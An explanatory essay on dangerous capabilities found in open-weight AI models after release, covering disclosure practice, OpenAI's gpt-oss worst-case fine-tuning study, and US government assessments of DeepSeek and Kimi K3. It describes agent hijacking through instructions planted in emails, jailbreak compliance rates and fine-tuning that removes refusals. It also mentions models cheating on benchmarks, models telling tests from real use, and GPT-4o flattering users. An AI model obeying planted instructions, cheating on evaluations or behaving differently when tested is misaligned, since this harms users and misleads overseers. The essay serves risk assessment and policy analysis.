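# Dangerous capabilities found in open-weight AI models after release

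## What disclosure assumes, and why released weights cannot be called back

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The developer of a closed model keeps this file private and lets people use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as a chat website or an API (an online interface for sending requests to the model). An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek's models are probably the best-known example. Others include the Kimi series from Moonshot AI and the GLM series from Z.ai, both also Chinese companies, and gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

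Sometimes a model turns out to have a dangerous capability, one that could help someone do severe harm, such as building working cyberattacks or weapons. The developer of a closed model can change its service the same day, but if the weights are public, many people may already have copies, and it is not obvious whom the finder should tell or what that would achieve. Computer security is the natural place to look for guidance, because researchers there have an established routine for handling findings that would help attackers.

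### How disclosure works for software

The standard procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw privately tells whoever can fix it before telling the public. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period during which they keep the finding quiet. The fixer writes a patch, which then comes out together with the details of the flaw. In a comment to the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, OpenAI (2024) gave the usual reason for the embargo, that defenders need time to patch their systems.

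A case from October 2026 shows the stages, and how badly they can go. Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had found one of them in 2024 but stalled for months over a fix. A private report from Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, finally forced the foundation to act. According to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Calif already had a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to attack a system) when it emailed a security engineer at the foundation to ask for an urgent meeting.

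The embargo did not hold. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Details then leaked one day before the scheduled disclosure (Poireault, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, 2026). The foundation also accused a software supplier, Chainguard, of breaking the embargo. Chainguard's chief executive answered that reports of attacks justified shipping fixes early, but Barnes rejected that defence in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026). The PHP project published four patched versions on 21 October, and some operators spent that day working out whether they ran PHP at all. Attackers became active on a large scale shortly after the release, when many servers were still running outdated PHP (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation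 Started Days Before Patches*, 2026).

This disclosure was messy, but it still achieved most of its purpose, because installing the new version permanently removed those two flaws from an operator's server.

### What fails once the weights are public

The disclosure routine relies on a party that can fix the flaw, users who receive the fix, and secrecy that lasts until they do. PHP had maintainers who could eventually write the patch, but the patch was slow to reach people's servers, and secrecy failed in the final days.

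The developer of a dangerous open-weight model can train and publish a safer version. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that there is no way to roll back every existing copy and no guarantee that users will adopt an update. Server operators want the PHP patch because they are the ones who suffer without it, but the most worrying users of a dangerous model want the dangerous ability and will keep the old file.

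That leaves secrecy, which may well hold for a while. But an embargo buys time for a repair, and here no repair is on its way. Anyone with the file can meanwhile run the same tests and find the same thing. (Silence might still buy time for defences elsewhere, such as repairs to the software that the model could attack, but that is a different bargain with different people.)

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

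A closed developer can also see how its models are used. OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It pointed out that the same hackers could have run published weights on their own hardware without dealing with the company.

The safeguards against misuse are training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and monitoring users. Filters and monitoring are part of the service around the model, so anyone running the weights on their own hardware can leave them out. The effect of refusal training is stored in the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning (training the model further). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing.

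The largest models cost much more to modify, and in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) think the risk there lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But they also point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Such derivatives are hard to track because people rename, merge and re-upload them, often without the original terms of use. Researchers have methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, but someone determined to hide the ancestry can defeat them.

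Licences that forbid misuse do not reliably prevent it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not someone with a saved copy.

Keeping hazardous material out of the training data is a more lasting safeguard, because it leaves less dangerous knowledge for anyone to bring back. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, a developer has to do it before knowing what the finished model can do.

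### Why a capability may come to light late

Developers test models before releasing them, but there are good reasons to doubt that they will always find every dangerous capability while they can still withhold the weights.

Most outside testers can start only once a model's weights are public. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI launched a call for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) when it released gpt-oss. This is a sensible way to recruit many testers, but anything they found would come too late to change the released copies.

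Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities from people who test only the released version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from OpenAI's own tests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, where human experts score roughly 20%, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the same model beat the experts. Part of the gain was new skill, and part came from the model no longer refusing.

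People with no bad intentions can also add a dangerous skill to a released model. For example, a biology company might retrain a model heavily for its own research, accidentally give it a hazardous ability, and publish the result. A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, because its performance depends on the tools it is used with, such as a web browser, a terminal for running commands, or software that splits a long job among several copies of the model. People keep improving these tools long after a release, so a model that was fairly harmless when it came out can be more useful to an attacker a year later.

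Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

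### OpenAI's attempt to find out beforehand

The gpt-oss study was a serious attempt to get around these problems. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build one of that quality from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

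They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level in its internal safety rules at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The modified model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its general ability stayed intact. In biology, it scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

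For hacking, the researchers gave the model extra training on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. They estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of them. On cyber ranges, simulated computer networks used to test a model's ability to carry out an attack, every model scored 0% without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified versions did not reach "High" in either field, and the company published the weights.

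This was a much harder test than asking the released model harmful questions and counting refusals, but the hacking result is less reassuring than it looks. In most of the failures, the model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These weaknesses are not specific to hacking, and developers work on them with every new model. The training puzzles also included no real, previously unknown software flaws, the surrounding tools were simple, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task.

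METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of them. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI never published the thresholds for "High". OpenAI said it had set some internally in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to reaching them.

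### Marginal risk, and the case for releasing anyway

The comparison with other open-weight models was meant to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Suppose a new open-weight model can answer 62 of 100 questions about a hazardous procedure, and a model that people downloaded last year can answer 60. Withholding the new model would protect almost nobody, even though its score might be alarming on its own. The situation with gpt-oss was roughly similar, because on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near its level.

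Judging a model by how much it adds to existing ones is reasonable for a single release but risky over a series of ten. If each new model scores two points higher than the last, each looks harmless beside its predecessor, yet the tenth can answer 80 questions. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also look at absolute risk. An open-weight model can also add risk when a closed model already has the same ability, because the closed model's developer can watch its users and withdraw access. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

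Open weights also have real benefits, which come from the same facts that make them impossible to recall. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. People can adapt a model to a language with too few speakers to interest a large company, and groups that could never afford to train a leading model can build on one. Safety researchers can look inside the model, which some of their work requires and an API does not allow. Security teams can inspect and adapt a model for their own defences without depending on a handful of suppliers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power as a benefit, while noting that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months.

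Whether the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks depends on how capable the model is, so the answer can change as models improve. In 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor these models and to act if their capabilities grew.

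## The US government's assessments of DeepSeek, 2025 and 2026

The US office that has done this monitoring most visibly is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after an executive order in 2023. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned it into CAISI, and NIST (2025) described its main job as being the AI industry's point of contact in government for testing and research. Many people expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up the industry, but the testing went on, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). (The name has since changed again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order in September 2026 replacing the term "artificial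 intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme from July 2025, had directed it to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), CAISI must also compare the abilities of US and "adversary" systems, track the use of foreign AI, judge the state of international competition, and look for security holes and foreign influence. CAISI therefore has to judge both whether a Chinese model is dangerous and whether American companies are ahead, and its DeepSeek assessment covered both questions.

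### How the tests worked

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1 from August. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's API. The results therefore apply to the models as anyone can download them, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service.

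Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance, and the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, V3.1 solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 74%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real bugs in published software, DeepSeek managed 55% and the US models 63 to 67%. The two sides were nearly level on science questions and mathematics, a point that FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) brings out. (FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.)

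Models sometimes cheat on tests like these, for instance by searching the web for a published solution. CAISI checked its own logs and attributed at least 0.3% of the successes on Cybench to cheating. Even a rate several times higher would be far too small to explain a 34-point gap.

The hijacking tests concerned agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an agent that sorts a company's incoming email might read a message telling it to forward the user's login codes to a stranger. If it forwards the codes rather than ignoring the instruction, it has been hijacked. For earlier tests of this kind, CAISI used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that gives the agent imitation tools in simulated settings such as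 an office and a bank.

Agents built on R1-0528, the DeepSeek model that best resisted planted instructions, still followed them 12 times as often on average as agents built on leading US models. In a simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

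A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusal training. CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique, and R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Ticong gives slightly different figures for requests about phishing, malware and similar uses, evidently because the exact rate depends on the test. DeepSeek complied with 95 to 100% of these requests and the US models with 5 to 12%.

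According to iHLS' *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*, CAISI tested for censorship with 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, measuring how often the answers agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points. V3.1 agreed with 5% of them in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the US models. NIST's headline claim that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such talking points as the US models fits the Chinese-language results, but in English the rate was only about double.

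### Dangerous capability, weak safeguards and risks to users

CAISI published these results under the heading "shortcomings and risks", but they concern three separate problems. A dangerous capability threatens outsiders, such as the owner of a network that someone attacks with the model's help. Weak safeguards make any of a model's abilities easier to misuse. Agent hijacking and political slant harm the model's users, most of whom aren't misusing it.

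The evidence for weak safeguards was strong and matched what private companies had already found. In January 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks used basic jailbreaks to get R1 to write malware and help with phishing emails, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). Enkrypt AI, a security company, got harmful content out of DeepSeek in 45% of its tests.

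But users can fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model, so weak refusal training matters less than the contrast between 94% and 8% suggests. The finding matters most for people who would never fine-tune the model, and for companies that run a public chatbot on a DeepSeek model.

CAISI also made a good case that the models put their own users at risk. In 37% of simulated attacks, an agent tried to give away login codes. A real company might have other protections, but it would still be reckless to connect such an agent to its real email.

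The 2025 assessment did not establish a dangerous capability. Solving 40% of a set of competition puzzles takes some hacking skill, but each puzzle is small and self-contained, and attacking a defended network requires completing many steps undetected. The jailbreak result does not establish a dangerous capability either, because a model can comply with a request for malware and produce code that does not run.

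There was some evidence that R1-0528 did not have a dangerous capability in biology. The modified gpt-oss had slightly outscored it on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI's advisers placed the modified gpt-oss below "High", so R1-0528 was probably below that level too.

DeepSeek's low scores on cyber tasks were mildly reassuring for safety, since a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to an attacker. Lutnick presented the scores as a reason not to rely on DeepSeek, which makes sense for a buyer choosing a supplier but has little to do with misuse.

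### Who learned of the findings, and when

By the time the assessment was published, the weights for R1 had been public for eight months, those for R1-0528 for four months and those for V3.1 for about six weeks. Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. V3.1 had handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many developers.

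CAISI announced its findings to everyone at once, through the press release and NIST's email bulletin. Neither mentions any earlier notice to DeepSeek, to hosting sites such as Hugging Face, or to businesses already running the models. There appears to be no public record that any of them learned of the findings earlier.

By contrast, DeepSeek could completely fix another problem that January because it controlled the database involved. Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered that DeepSeek had left the database exposed on the internet, and anyone who came across it could take full control of it. DeepSeek secured it before Wiz published its findings, while few people knew about the problem.

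Advance notice of CAISI's results would have achieved less. DeepSeek could have filtered out common jailbreaks in its own app and API and trained its next model to resist hijacking, but it could not have changed the copies that people already had. Hosting sites could have added a warning to the download page. The businesses running DeepSeek agents could do the most, for example by limiting what an agent can access, requiring a person's approval before it sends anything, or switching to another model.

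CAISI could not know who most of these businesses were, because people can download weights without telling anyone how they plan to use them. A public announcement was the only way to reach them all. Publishing the hijacking results without an embargo was therefore probably the right choice, although giving DeepSeek a few days' notice would have done little harm.

The press release's framing deserves more criticism than the lack of notice. In it, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The full report was much more cautious. The trade publication MeriTalk quotes a disclaimer in which CAISI said that its measurements had known methodological limitations and that it was not claiming any model was superior. The researchers also described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily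 Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

NIST updated the web page on 20 November 2025 without a note explaining the change. The update probably did not change the main figures, because Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported the same ones on 3 October.

Politicians and policy analysts responded quickly to the results. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped they would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Several governments had already restricted the DeepSeek app. FDD concluded that DeepSeek had improved quickly despite US export controls, and argued for broader controls and stricter enforcement.

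DeepSeek's safeguards changed much less. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of the 2026 model V4 Pro published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the model refused every harmful request when testers asked directly, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged, even through the API. DeepSeek had therefore left a known weakness open in the service it controls, where it could install a fix itself.

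Open weights allow other people to try to make a model safer. By October 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University had produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of DeepSeek-R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. It could help a company looking for a safer model, but it doesn't change the original.

### Criticisms of the 2025 assessment

Hartford's essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the fullest attack on the assessment, calls CAISI's work a political hit piece that presents the protection of American companies as security research. Hartford makes "uncensored" open-weight models, which do not refuse requests, and so has a stake in the argument.

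Hartford is largely right about the framing. The AI Action Plan openly calls for judgements about international competition, and Lutnick's statement reads like an advertisement for American products. But the results can be correct whatever the motive for the test. Palo Alto Networks and Enkrypt AI had reported weak safeguards months before the Action Plan existed. Anyone who doubts the results can also repeat the public tests, since the weights are public.

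The private benchmarks are harder to defend on this ground, and Hartford objects that nobody outside CAISI can reproduce them. CAISI has a reasonable motive for keeping some tests private, because developers may train on the questions in public tests, deliberately or by accident. But outsiders then have to trust CAISI's scoring, and Lutnick's remarks made it harder for them to do so.

Hartford also objects to the choice of comparison models. CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, all open-weight families from outside China. Hartford thinks including them would have shown that weak safeguards are common among open models, not peculiar to DeepSeek. CAISI did include one open-weight US model, gpt-oss, which Hartford says is also very easy to jailbreak. But one model is a small sample, and the headline figures average the US models together.

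CAISI could run DeepSeek's weights without any surrounding service, but people normally reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through services that can have their own filters. Some of the gap in jailbreaking may therefore come from the services rather than the models. The comparison is useful to a business choosing a product, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek is more careless than other developers who publish their weights.

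Hartford also wanted a comparison with GPT-3 from 2020, to see how vulnerable American models were at an earlier stage. This would have been interesting as history, but nobody choosing a model in 2025 was considering GPT-3. The complaint that CAISI never tested American models for American bias is stronger. CAISI left this out because its instructions concern foreign influence, but users who wanted a neutral model still learned about only one kind of slant.

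The last major criticism is that the assessment does not clearly distinguish between different ways of using DeepSeek. People who use the company's app or API send their data to servers in China. People who run the weights on their own machines send no data to anyone. If an outside company hosts the model, privacy depends on that company. Hartford suggests that anyone who doubts this run the model locally and watch their network traffic, which should show nothing leaving the machine.

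This is a good answer to the rumours spread online after the report that the weights contained spyware, but CAISI had reported none. Hijacking does not require spyware, because a hijacked agent sends the login codes through the email account that its owner gave it. CAISI tested the weights directly, so its hijacking results apply to people who host the model themselves as well as to DeepSeek's customers.

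Even so, each result's importance depends on how the model is used. Jailbreaks don't matter to someone running the model alone at home, who could remove the refusals anyway. Hijacking matters only when the model works as an agent and reads material that strangers can influence. The press release warned of risks to "application developers, consumers and U.S. national security" without separating these cases, so a reader could easily have concluded that all uses of DeepSeek were equally risky.

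### The assessment of DeepSeek V4

CAISI tested V4 Pro, another open-weight model, in April 2026 and published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) on 1 May. DeepSeek's own results compared V4 with American models that were about two months old by then, so CAISI's evaluation came at most about two months after V4's release. Again, CAISI did not mention giving DeepSeek or anyone else earlier notice.

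This time CAISI tried to measure how far DeepSeek was behind. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treated the models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as the model gets better or the task gets easier.

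CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five fields. It then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored about 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored about 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

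Some of the individual results, as percentages of tasks solved, were as follows.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (moving software to another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
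| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |

CAISI concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek had reported results for V4 that were level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both sets of results could be accurate, because they came from different tests. V4 did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report and worse on several others, including PortBench, which CAISI had kept private.

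This supports the use of private tests, despite Hartford's doubts about them. CAISI also took more care to show that it had not picked tests to suit a conclusion, by committing to its benchmarks in advance. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The main weakness is in the hacking result, which matters most for safety. CAISI estimated V4's 32% score from only some of the 285 puzzles.

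The 2025 press release stressed that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, with GPT-5-mini doing similar work to V3.1 for 35% less. In 2026, however, V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this comparison without comment from the Commerce Secretary, in a document that reads much more like a technical report. Its publication of a result favourable to DeepSeek is some evidence against the idea that it publishes only what suits American companies.

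The V4 evaluation was also narrower. CAISI did not report results for hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship, although it had run a larger version of the censorship test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 in December 2025. CAISI (2025) cautioned that the Kimi K2 scores were not directly comparable with the earlier DeepSeek scores. A company that had stopped using R1 because of hijacking could not learn from the evaluation whether V4 was any safer.

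The evaluation compared dangerous capabilities more precisely. V4 did about as well on the hacking puzzles as GPT-5.4 mini, a small model already available to the public, and far worse than GPT-5.5. CAISI did not say whether that level of skill was dangerous in a model that nobody can withdraw.

The eight-month lag is probably more useful to defenders than any of the separate scores, because it roughly estimates how long they have to prepare between a capability appearing in closed models and reaching open-weight ones. The estimate is rough partly because CAISI compared American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones, and partly because it averaged over five fields. CAISI described an American lead that tends to stay at roughly eight months, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took the evaluation to mean that Chinese developers were losing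 ground.

### The pause in publication

A month later, CAISI stopped publishing reports. Officials had told it to pause publication while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a classified process to measure the hacking ability of advanced models. It let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

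CAISI had already lost influence that spring. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites the DeepSeek research as valuable because it helped businesses and developers avoid unsafe Chinese models. The case for publishing is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a private warning to DeepSeek would not help a company already running R1 on its own servers.

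The pause was short, at least for Chinese models. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on 8 July, published the assessment, and went on to assess Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, an American model released in February. That lag of about four months is half the overall lag CAISI estimated for V4. CAISI (2026) also brought back the hijacking and jailbreaking tests, and acknowledged that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, a qualification missing from the 2025 press release on DeepSeek.

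## Kimi K3: tested after launch but before the weights were public

CAISI published all its DeepSeek assessments after the weights were public, but its assessment of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out before. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 only as a service, through its website, apps and an API, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. For the next four days, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

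Moonshot released the weights on schedule. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on 27 July that they were on Hugging Face as a 1.56-terabyte download.

Moonshot AI explained in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that it was using the time before the weights' release to settle technical details with the businesses that would host the model and the maintainers of open-source software for running it. The post doesn't mention waiting for safety tests. Its list of limitations warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, but doesn't mention hacking.

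### Two tests of hacking ability

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) ran one test of a single difficult skill, writing exploits, and one test of a whole attack.

The exploit test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 flaws from after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working exploit. It earns credit for each stage it reaches: crashing the program, reading and changing memory that should be off limits, and finally running any code it chooses on the target, known as arbitrary code execution.

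The other test was "The Last Ones", a cyber range that experts built to resemble a company's network. It has about 20 machines in four subnets, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

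The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores, which are shown here with the other results. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking before K3.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
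| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3's entire ExploitBench score came from the intermediate stages. Its work on those stages could save a skilled attacker some effort but would still leave an unskilled one without a working exploit.

The result on "The Last Ones" is more worrying, because K3 finished the range in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released models, all closed, had finished it in earlier testing, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

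K3 succeeded in only one of ten runs, but an attacker can try many networks. If its true success rate on such a network is 10%, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 of them has about an 88% chance of getting all the way through at least one. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

The range was also easier to attack than a real network in important ways. It had no defenders or defensive software, K3 was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm, and the designers had deliberately left a path through it. The test therefore gives good reason to worry about neglected networks, but it is little evidence of what K3 could do against well-run ones.

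### What "preliminary" meant

The institutes ran only some of their usual hacking tests. They attributed this to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" and didn't elaborate. But outsiders could normally reach K3 only through Moonshot's own service at that point, and a government might reasonably hesitate to send its private test questions to a company's servers.

CAISI also placed K3 on its scale of overall hacking ability, using a method similar to the one it used for DeepSeek V4. K3's estimate has a much wider margin of error because it relies only on ExploitBench, while the estimates for the other models combine results from several areas of hacking.

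ExploitBench may have understated K3's ability. In October, Moonshot reported that K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks in an in-house test of exploiting real flaws, where success required arbitrary code execution. (The similarity to K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench is a coincidence, since ExploitBench gives partial credit.) Moonshot's test allowed three attempts and supplied a hint, so it may have been easier. Still, K3 apparently achieved arbitrary code execution fairly often in other software, although it never reached that last stage in V8.

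The assessment had two larger gaps concerning what people could do with K3 later. It covered only hacking, not biology or whether strangers could hijack an agent built on K3. The institutes also tested K3 only as Moonshot served it. Wallace and colleagues had fine-tuned gpt-oss to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it, but the institutes reported no such attempt with K3, and they could not have retrained it on their own machines without the weights.

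UK AISI planned further tests of K3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that July, describes AISI's usual procedure, which includes 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty as well as several cyber ranges. AISI intended to test K3 the same way "once its weights are publicly released". The fullest test would therefore start too late for its results to affect the release.

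K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the range. The institutes tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most these models could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. The 44-point gap on ExploitBench is therefore a gap in ability. The gap in the help an ordinary attacker could get was probably smaller, because a weaker model that always helps can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses.

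*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) presented the assessment as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. That is fair as a comment on who is ahead, but it understates the risk. For someone who wants a model that nobody can monitor or switch off, the relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2, which K3 beat on both tests.

### What the days before the weights were good for

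Anyone who wanted to act on the assessment had four days. They could have asked Moonshot to wait, warned defenders privately, or urged Moonshot to retrain the model.

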